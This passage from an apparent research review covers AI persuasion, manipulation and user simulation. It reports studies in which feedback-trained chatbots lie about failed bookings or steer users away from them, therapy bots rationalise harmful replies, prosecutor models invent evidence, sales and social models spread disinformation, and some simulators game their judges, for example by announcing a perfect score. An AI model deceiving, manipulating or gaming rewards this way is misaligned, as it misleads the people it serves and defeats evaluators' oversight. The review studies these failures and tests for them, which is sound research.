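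Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy. Mixing ordinary safety-training data into each round of training helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round often reduced the harm, but in the booking environment the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no problems in the trained chatbots. When a therapy chatbot wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

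### Are these users changed or only exploited?

In therapy talk and political questions, each simulated user rates a single reply and the conversation ends. These users have a character but no state that could change. In the two-reply environments, another model acts as a transition model. For action advice, it estimates how likely the user is to try the harmful activity after reading the reply, and a line added to the conversation records whether they did. This changes the user's circumstances, and so their later ratings, but not their tastes.

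Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" for this reason. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in preferences or values. The therapy chatbot takes advantage of a wish for encouragement that the user already has. The testbed therefore can't show whether a chatbot would make users more gullible or dependent now to get better ratings later, as the prank-clip service does with its viewer. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. But training was unstable at that length, which they attribute to their method. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves.

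The testbed is two years old, and its models were small even then. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, since the booking tool always fails and the harmful activity always turns out to be enjoyable. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They ran no experiments with real users, but they cite work from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

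### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced the single user with an audience. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people, each with a different short biography, who commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

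The next table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50 per cent means no improvement. The last two columns show how many messages GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
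| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou mostly report the changes as relative increases, which makes them look large. For example, Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14 per cent, from about 23 flagged pitches out of 1,024 to about 27. The strongest result is Qwen's on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

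The effect also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The models gained at least as much appeal on average as before. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, but the average rise in election disinformation fell from 25 per cent to zero, and the rise in social media disinformation fell from 71 to 9 per cent. Every comparison is with the untrained model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of further training on the model's own writing. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would be a useful control.

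El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This is very close to the simulated result, though it doesn't show whether misleading pitches did any better than honest ones. (The section on realism looks at how well language models stand in for people more generally.)

The audience members have fixed biographies and choose once, with no memory of earlier messages. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer might receive a plastic case, send it back and avoid the seller. The simulated customer never finds out, so the dishonesty has no later consequences for the seller. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalise fabricated claims and so reduce the problem.

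### Training to change someone's mind

A persuasion policy observes the claim it is arguing for and the conversation so far, and its action is the next argument. The reward might be a change in the persuadee's stated belief, a donation or an agreement to buy something. In most of the experiments below, the reward comes from the persuadee's own report of what it now believes. The difficult part is assigning credit to each argument, because if someone changes their mind after the fifth, the first four may have helped or had no effect.

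*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes persuasion among eight tasks for training assistants with simulated users. The simulated user starts by strongly agreeing with a controversial statement, and the assistant tries to move it to strong disagreement, six levels away. After each argument, one call to a language model produces both the user's reply and its new position. The reward is the number of levels the user has moved towards disagreement, divided by six.

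Suppose the persuadee doesn't move after the first argument, moves two levels after the second and one after the third. The rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1/6. If each argument gets only its own reward, the first gets no credit, however useful it was. Qian and colleagues found that training on such sparse rewards quickly collapsed. They compared several alternatives:

- Equal credit gives every argument in the conversation the same amount.
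- Reward-to-go gives each argument its own reward plus a discounted share of all later ones. With a discount of 0.8, the three arguments get 0.37, 0.47 and 0.17.
- A rescaling rule gives every argument at least half a point and adds more for larger shifts.

The whole conversation also needs a score, because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Adding up the rewards gives 0.5 here, no matter when the shifts happen. Discounting later rewards gives 0.37, and would give 0.47 if the same shifts came one argument earlier. Across the eight tasks, the discounted score worked better than the plain sum, and how credit was divided within a conversation mattered less.

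The gains in persuasion were modest. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.40 before training, or about 2.4 levels per conversation, and between 0.45 and 0.58 afterwards, depending on the credit rule. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.53 without this training. The test had only 42 statements, so small differences are weak evidence. Qian and colleagues also tried their models on real people, but only in two guessing games. They report no measure of deception. *EAU* (2026) has since adopted the suite as a benchmark for another training method.

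The reward rule may also have a loophole. A move back towards agreement brings no reward, but no penalty either. If each position is compared only with the one before it, a persuadee who moves two levels, returns and moves two levels again gives the policy as much reward as one who moves four levels and stays there.

### Rewarding each argument separately

Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, avoid the problem of sharing credit by treating each argument as a task of its own. After every exchange, they ask the persuadee how far it agrees with the claim, on a scale from 0 to 4, and how far it agrees with the opposite claim. The score combines the two answers:

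agreement = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

A persuadee that agrees with everything answers 4 both times and scores 0.5, the same as one with no opinion. The reward for an argument is the rise in this score divided by the gap between the starting score and full agreement. A rise from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a reward of 1/3, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 gives 1/2. The policy is myopic because the reward covers only the immediate shift.

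The persuader is a 3-billion-parameter model. It first lists objections to its claim, and a small classifier then estimates from the conversation how strongly the persuadee holds each one. The table shows how far a Qwen2.5 persuader moved three different persuadees, in points out of 100, averaged over three sets of topics.

| Persuadee | Untrained persuader | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with both aids |
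|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

The persuader with both aids moved the three persuadees by 17.5 points on average, compared with 12.5 for the much larger GPT-4o. But the gain was largest with the persuadee it had trained on. Plain reinforcement learning made the persuader worse with Phi-4. This suggests that it had partly learned what works on one model, a problem discussed in a later section. The persuader trained this way also learned to repeat itself. In longer conversations, its progress levelled off after about three arguments, and by the tenth it was only about a point ahead of the untrained model, while the persuader with both aids kept gaining.

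Han and colleagues found that the trained persuader conceded points, looked for common ground and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained one, and relied less on emotion and authority. It also cited evidence slightly more often. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because the comparison measured how often arguments cited evidence, not whether the evidence was real.

To check the persuadee's reports, human experts read 100 conversations and judged its final attitude from what it had said. Their judgments matched its own report in 78 per cent of cases. The reports therefore mostly fit what the persuadee said, but the test doesn't show that the same arguments would have convinced a person.

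### Does training to persuade increase deception?

Answering this question requires a setting in which the truth is known. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes each situation by a short list of facts. In one, a seller who knows the true features of a house tries to get a buyer to view it. After each of the seller's messages, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about each feature.

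Their measure, belief misalignment, is based on the distance between those beliefs and the truth. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the house has a garage, and the seller's vague answer about parking raises this to 80 per cent. If there is no garage, the buyer's error has grown from 0.5 to 0.8, though the seller may not have said anything literally false. An older measure recorded only how far beliefs moved, so it would have rated an honest answer as equally deceptive if it changed the buyer's belief by the same amount. Belief misalignment also matched human judgements of deception better than the four other measures that Abdulhai and colleagues tested.

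Abdulhai and colleagues found deception in about 26 per cent of turns even when the models had harmless-looking instructions. Models trained on human feedback deceived at an average rate of 43 per cent, but this comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that the training caused the deception. They then used reinforcement learning to discourage deception instead of rewarding persuasion alone. The resulting model was 77.6 per cent less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models.

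The buyer's beliefs change during the conversation, but it has no reason to suspect the seller. In the formal model behind the measure, the listener assumes each stated fact is very probably true, much like the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' work. A listener who became suspicious after one false claim would limit how much a dishonest seller could gain.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only persuasion earns reward. They used records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played a juror and reported a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct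 formatting. Fabrication was relatively easy to identify because any evidence not on the list was invented.

With jurors who started at a probability of 0.1, training increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Fabricated claims on the test cases rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training with jurors who were harder to convince led to more fabrication. By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor invented evidence in 73 per cent of trials if its training jurors had started at 0.5, and in nearly all trials if they had started at 0.1. The trained models also invented more in two tasks they hadn't trained on, the house viewing from Abdulhai and colleagues and a conversation about nutrition.

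Honest arguments could also have earned reward. In an analysis of 8,800 conversations that allowed for differences between cases, prompts and models, Wei and colleagues found that fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with a large shift, but so were some legitimate tactics, including logical argument. A reward based on belief alone doesn't distinguish legitimate tactics from the others, so training can settle on whichever tactics the model finds first.

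Some of the fabrication was not deliberate. Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor whether its own invented claims were true, and trained versions accepted more of them than untrained versions did, even when both judged the same claims. They made more mistakes when asked during the trial than outside it. Training had therefore made the model more inclined to invent evidence and worse at telling it from real evidence. A definition of manipulation that requires intent might miss much of this fabrication, even though it still misleads the juror.

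Teaching the model to detect fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a small number of honest examples to learn from, and a penalty for misconduct. The resulting models balanced the two about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

The juror is the least realistic part of the experiment. A rational juror with correct assumptions about the cases and the prosecutor would not change her average belief, as in the example from Kamenica and Gentzkow. This juror's average rises from 0.1 to 0.96, so it behaves more like someone who doesn't know that prosecutors can invent evidence. The same language model also audits the arguments for fabrication, so it can spot invented evidence when that is its task. A juror who checked each claim against the list might remove the prosecutor's incentive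 to fabricate. The juror also never learns the truth after the trial, so it can't respond by trusting the next prosecutor less.

### What makes a simulated persuadee change its mind?

In the experiments by Qian, Han and Wei and their colleagues, the persuadee's stated position changes during the conversation. A language model produces each new position by reading the transcript, with no separate rule governing the change, so deleting the transcript would return the persuadee to the position its prompt gave it. The experiments can test which arguments change the model's position within a conversation, but not whether the change lasts, whether repeated contact makes someone easier to persuade, or whether they later regret the change.

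A simulated user's changes in preference can also be scripted. In *ACCORD* (2026), which tests assistants on shopping and travel tasks, the simulated user's prompt might specify that the user wants strawberry protein powder but will settle for vanilla, or will ask for a certain pack size only if the assistant mentions it. These preferences are all in the script from the start, even though they appear to the assistant to shift or form during the conversation. The assistant can only bring out preferences that are already there, so a policy can't gain by creating new ones.

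Other researchers are building persuadees whose beliefs follow an explicit rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains language models to update their beliefs as a mathematical model of a person would. One such model, from the economist David Grether, adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

new odds = (old odds)^β × (strength of the evidence)^α

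If both exponents are 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If α is 0.5, the person underreacts to evidence, so a fact that should move them from 50 to 60 per cent moves them only to 55. The training draws both exponents at random between 0.5 and 1.5, and some versions mix in other types of receiver, including people who update in a motivated way. Because the rule is known, an experimenter could train the same persuader against each type and see which departures from Bayes' rule make dishonesty an effective strategy.

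*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) builds psychological mechanisms into the simulated persuadee and reads its beliefs from the language model's internal probabilities instead of asking for them. The persuader is rewarded for the change in those beliefs after each turn, so each argument gets its own feedback, even if it shifts the persuadee's belief before the persuadee says it has changed its mind. The method also gives the persuader more direct information about its target than it would have about a real person.

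## Do language-model users yield to persuasion as people do?

The persuaders in the last section learned what changes a language model's answers. To judge whether the same methods would work on people, researchers need to know how people respond to persuasive chatbots: how far their views shift on average, how much people differ, how they resist, how long a change lasts and which tactics work. A faithful simulated user would have to match people in all of these respects, and matching them in one doesn't guarantee matching them in the others.

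### How people respond

The average shift in people's views depends heavily on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted in naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on the study's five-point scale), and the open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.49 points).

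The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to discuss basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. This explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who received its arguments was still just 0.068 standard deviations. Its remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Most simulated persuasion experiments resemble the open conversation, because the persuadee has to discuss the persuader's topic. These experiments would therefore overstate what a chatbot could achieve in ordinary use, even if the simulated persuadee were perfectly realistic.

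The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran three experiments in which over 76,000 people encountered 19 models arguing about more than 700 political issues. Velez and colleagues quote the finding that long, information-dense conversations shifted attitudes most, and the caution that people may not choose to have such conversations outside a study. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen (2025) reports persuasive effects of 12 to 16 percentage points for frontier models.

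People are also about as easy to mislead as to correct. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against it. Belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two changes could be due to chance.

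People varied widely around these averages. In the same experiment, 16 per cent of the people the chatbot argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those it argued into one. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a claim after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people in this analysis, 44 hardly moved. The other 40 moved about eleven times as far on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back. A simulated user that always shifted by the average amount would resemble neither group.

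People can resist persuasion by becoming suspicious as well as by disagreeing. Participants in the covert campaign were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. People can also learn to resist. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who first role-played the training of a language model had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded by an AI agent than the control group.

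Some of the effect fades. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Persuadees like those in the last section, whose changed beliefs exist only in the transcript, cannot reproduce this fading. People can also change in ways other than belief. Gausen describes long-running studies in which people increasingly sought the company of an AI system while enjoying it less, which a simulator with a single number for satisfaction could not represent.

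Evidence seems to matter a great deal in persuasion. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes earlier work in which a chatbot's effect on conspiracy beliefs disappeared when it argued without counterevidence. But the evidence doesn't have to be true. In a study by Costello and colleagues, the standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points. When told to use only accurate information, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but remained about as good at reducing it.

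Explicit psychological tactics may add less to an AI system's influence than one might expect. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. An assistant with a hidden aim led people to switch to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of financial decisions and 42 per cent of emotional ones. With a neutral assistant, people switched in either 28 or 36 per cent of financial decisions (the paper gives both figures) and 13 per cent of emotional ones. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of established tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency, did not significantly change how often people switched.

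### The same arguments, put to people and to models

On the forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. They asked eight language models to play the poster and say whether each reply had changed their view. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

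The models made similar numbers of mistakes but in different directions. From the error rates in the paper, one can work out how often three of them accepted each kind of reply:

| Model | Accepted replies that had persuaded the person | Accepted replies that had not |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% |

Overall, GLM was too resistant and Gemini far too receptive, and neither distinguished well between arguments that persuaded people and arguments that didn't. Of the eight models, four were too receptive, three too resistant and one balanced. One size of Qwen2.5 was too receptive and another too resistant. GPT-4o-mini, which played the audience in El and Zou's experiments, was one of the resistant models and agreed least with the human posters.

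The models also responded to different features of the replies than people did. People were more likely to accept a reply that brought in material from outside the original post, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to it. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Overweighting credibility could mislead a persuader that learns from these models, because appeals to authority were associated with smaller shifts in people in the conversations that Moore and colleagues recorded.

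The forum is an imperfect benchmark because its users have asked for counterarguments, and some of the unmarked replies may have failed only because the poster never read them. Unread replies would make every model look worse than it is, but wouldn't explain why the models differ on how easily people yield. The wording of the task also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight predicted more resistance.

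Moore and colleagues compared whole conversations. They tested an ordinary language model, prompted to play the persuadee, against one of their own design that stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network. The network links a claim, such as "social media are making people stupid", to a few supporting beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention spans. After each message, the simulator takes three steps:

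1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments and rates how strongly each supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it bears on and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, giving more weight to arguments in the style that this particular persuadee responds to.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

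Another language model scored how human the persuadee seemed in conversations with people and with each simulator, using the text and the belief ratings after every turn. People averaged 80.0 out of 100, the network 81.3 and the prompted model 64.7. The prompted model scored 64.2 when its prompt also described the network's structure, so the improvement seems to come from storing and updating the beliefs outside the language model rather than from information about how they are connected.

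The prompted model was also too easy to persuade. A deliberately naive persuader shifted it by 0.076 in the intended direction, but shifted the network-based persuadee by 0.069 in the opposite direction. The choice of persuadee also changed how leading language models ranked as persuaders. A company that compared its models on only one simulated persuadee might therefore release the more manipulative model, believing it was safer.

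Two other comparisons tested predictions of individual people's reactions. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Language models' predictions of the shifts in belief correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for about 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. Some models consistently overestimated the shifts, and others consistently underestimated them. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used 176 simulated Republicans, each with the age, gender, race, media trust and other traits of a real participant. The simulated readers overestimated how much rewriting news stories to remove bias would help.

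In a smaller experiment by Breum and colleagues, summarised in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), a simulated climate sceptic gave less weight to factual knowledge than people do. The experiment used one language model and one topic, but if the difference is general, training against such simulated users would undervalue the evidence that seems to matter most to people.

Language models do much better at predicting the average results of experiments. According to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), estimates derived from GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 real effects from 70 survey experiments. This is strong evidence that a model can predict which messages will work better on average. It is weaker evidence that a model can predict the size of the effects, because predictions that were all double the real effects would still have a perfect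 correlation. It is also little evidence about how much responses vary between people. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) notes that simulated respondents can give plausible answers while misrepresenting both the distribution of answers and the differences between subgroups.

### Too polite to be customers

More general tests compare simulated users with people doing the same task. Several use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles shopping and airline requests from a customer, usually played by a language model. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance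 on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, which combines behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers gave all their details at once and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people would complain. They also rated the agent more favourably than people did.

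The same team's later paper, *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of this to the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. It reports that some of the most heavily assistant-tuned models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the weakest at behaving like real customers. But another leading model, GPT-5.1, came close to the top of the earlier comparison, ahead of several small models trained specifically to imitate users.

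None of these tests measures whether a customer changes their mind. The ChangeMyView results suggest that a simulated user can never complain and still hold on to the opinion its prompt assigned, because three of the eight models there were more stubborn than people.

### Training simulators to pass as human

Several teams now train language models to be better users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, base the reward on Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person. A language-model judge sees a user's earlier messages, the conversation so far and two possible replies, one from the real user and one from the simulator. It gives a score from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the human's, to 7, if the simulator's does. The reward is:

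reward = (the score or 5, whichever is lower, − 1) / 6

A simulator that leaves the judge undecided scores 4 and receives a reward of 0.5. Every score from 5 up receives 0.67, so the simulator gains nothing by seeming far more human than the person it imitates. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because simulators in early experiments had learned to exploit the judge. Human judges picked the trained simulator's text over the real user's 57 per cent of the time for chat messages and 50 per cent of the time for Reddit comments.

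In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) replace the judge with a small classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones. When the classifier was fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps. They also rewarded the simulator for conveying everything in its assigned task. Of the resulting model's conversations, 46.2 per cent were both natural and complete, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator.

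The ODYSSIM team instead changed what the model learns from. They continued training a base model, one not yet made into an assistant, on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets, then used reinforcement learning on 23 tasks that involve imitating or understanding people. The finished 8-billion-parameter model reacted to the τ-bench agent almost exactly as people did, scoring 93.2 against 93.5 for people. But some intermediate models had learned to cheat. In one task, where a language model judged the quality of a simulated relationship, the simulator began saying in its dialogue that the relationship deserved a perfect score. A detector and a penalty nearly eliminated this.

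*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) improves the written description from which a simulator plays a particular person. The method simulates a conversation from the description, compares it with the real one and revises the description to include what it missed. One round raised the similarity score from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.1. The improved descriptions also preserved more of the variety among real users. This should help simulators reproduce the differences in how people respond to persuasion, provided that the descriptions capture how easily each person changes their mind.

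In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) train simulated users to produce a private thought and a satisfaction rating before each reply. Real chat logs contain neither, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them for the training data by inferring what each user had probably thought. The simulator's hidden state is therefore partly another model's guess about people, and it records satisfaction with the assistant rather than belief in what the assistant said.

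### Why a human-sounding reply is not enough

If an argument persuades one person in five, a simulator that gives in every time has a rate of persuasion five times too high. Each of its replies, if naturally worded, could still pass a Turing test, because a real person might also give in. A classifier trained on many conversations could in principle detect the excess, but only if those conversations included enough attempts at persuasion. Gul et al. and Naous et al. both train on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations in which people mostly ask for help with tasks.

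Rewarding a simulator for staying on task could even make it less open to persuasion. If a customer set out to buy a cheap phone and the assistant talked them into an expensive one, they might never mention their original budget. A simulated customer would lose points for that omission under Gul and colleagues' reward, so training may favour simulated users who stick to their plans.

A better test would compare changes of belief directly. Moore and colleagues do this by matching simulated persuadees with real people who started from the same beliefs and comparing where they ended up. Researchers could also rerun the experiment by Costello and colleagues with simulated participants. If these participants responded as people do, their beliefs would move by about 13 points on average in either direction, with a few large shifts among many small ones. If they moved readily towards the truth but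 hardly at all towards a conspiracy theory, they would be a poor test for deception, even if their replies sounded natural.

### How the errors distort a test

In the earlier two-taste example, serving users was worth 10, and pushing them towards a more profitable taste was worth 12.9 if one push in five succeeded. Suppose simulated users yield at that rate, but real people yield to only one push in twenty. Pushing real people is then worth 6.2, less than serving them, so the test would show an incentive that doesn't exist with real people. If the rates were reversed, the test would miss a real incentive.

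Safety training is a plausible cause of the second error. A model that has learned to reject false or harmful claims may go on rejecting them when it plays a gullible person. The ODYSSIM paper cites evidence that prompting alone is not enough to make models show the less desirable sides of human behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which a bias towards accuracy led groups of language models to agree, whereas people in the conspiracy experiments showed no preference for the truth.

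An over-agreeable persuadee exaggerates the reward for trying to persuade someone instead of leaving them alone. But if it accepts weak arguments almost as often as strong ones, as Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did, a persuader has little to gain by inventing better evidence. A chatbot also gains little by flattering a simulated user who rates every reply highly. A moderately stubborn persuadee can make such tactics more rewarding, as the harder-to-convince jurors did in the courtroom experiments by Wei and colleagues.

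*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using simulated people for a narrower purpose, to find out how readily a model attempts manipulation. The researchers tell each simulated participant in the prompt how much to resist, and they run separate experiments with real people. Using simulated participants also lets them try more aggressive instructions than would be acceptable with real ones. The simulated person still influences what the model attempts, but the researchers don't have to treat that person's change of mind as a measurement.

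A simulated persuadee that yields at the right average rate can also mislead if that rate doesn't vary as it does among people. Suppose that half of all people never yield to a push and the other half yield to one push in five. A simulator that matches only the average will have everyone yielding to one push in ten. Pushing is then worth 9.5 per person and serving is worth 10, so the best policy is to serve everyone. In the real population, a policy that can tell the two groups apart earns 12.9 from each person in the second group by pushing them and 10 from each person in the first by serving them.

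## Can a user model be learned from interaction logs?

Researchers can fit a simulated user to records of what real people watched and clicked, instead of relying on a language model to predict how people behave. This raises what statisticians call an identification problem. The records contain people's choices but not their preferences, so several simulated users may fit the records equally well and yet respond very differently to a new policy.

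Suppose a viewer's clicks on sport videos rise from 10 in one week to 15 in the next and 20 in the third. If the service showed her 50 sport videos in the first week, 75 in the second and 100 in the third, she clicked on a fifth of them each time, and nothing about her needs to have changed. Now suppose it showed her 50 every week, so her click rate rose from 20 to 30 to 40 per cent. At least three explanations still fit:

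- Every sport video she is shown raises her click rate by 0.2 percentage points, which adds up to 10 points a week.
- Her taste for sport is growing by 10 points a week anyway, perhaps because a friend has taken up football.
- Her tastes are fixed. She has always clicked on half of all climbing videos and a tenth of other sport. The service has gradually discovered this, and has raised climbing from a quarter of its sport videos to a half and then three-quarters.

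The table shows the click rate that each explanation predicts for week five if the service changes the amount of sport in week four.

| Explanation | After a week with no sport | After a week with 100 sport videos |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations change her taste | 50% | 70% |
| Her taste is growing anyway | 60% | 60% |
| The service discovered an old taste | 40% | 40% |

The last row assumes that climbing stays at three-quarters of the sport she sees. Only the first explanation gives a policy an incentive to change her preferences, so the result of a manipulation test depends on which explanation the researcher builds into the simulator.

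Records of a million viewers with the same history would not show whether recommendations caused the growth, because the service showed all of them 50 sport videos a week. More detailed categories would reveal the preference for climbing, but she may have other preferences that no category captures. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) makes the general point that even unlimited data cannot distinguish two models that imply the same pattern of interactions. The modeller's assumptions then determine which of the two the training produces.

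Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result about biased users. Their user repeatedly picks one of several options, sees whether it succeeds and updates her beliefs, while an observer sees her picks but not the outcomes. Suppose an option succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but she mistakes half of its failures for successes, so it seems to her to succeed 70 per cent of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased user with the same starting beliefs whose option does succeed 70 per cent of the time. However long the observer watches, no analysis of the picks can do better than guessing which of the two users made them.

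The observer can sometimes detect a user's bias by interfering. To test for confirmation bias, which makes a user overlook the failures of an option she already trusts, the observer can make that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give it up, while a biased one will probably keep choosing it. This test may miss a bias that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. For example, a user who misses some successes but notices every failure would react to a run of failures just as an unbiased user does.

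### Random recommendations

A milder way to interfere is to pick some recommendations at random, so that the logs also cover items the service doesn't promote. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) warns that if a model doesn't account for how the service chooses what to show, its estimates of users' preferences will be mixed up with what they were shown.

The largest dataset of this kind described here is *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022), collected on the Kuaishou app over about two weeks. The app occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with one chosen at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling the user. The published data covers 27,285 users, who were shown random videos 1,186,059 times, or about 43 times each. It records 12 kinds of response, such as clicks, likes and viewing time.

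Showing a viewer random videos helps to distinguish a change in her taste from the service's discovery of a taste she already had. Her click rate on random sport videos will rise if her taste for sport is growing, but stay level if the service has only discovered that she likes climbing.

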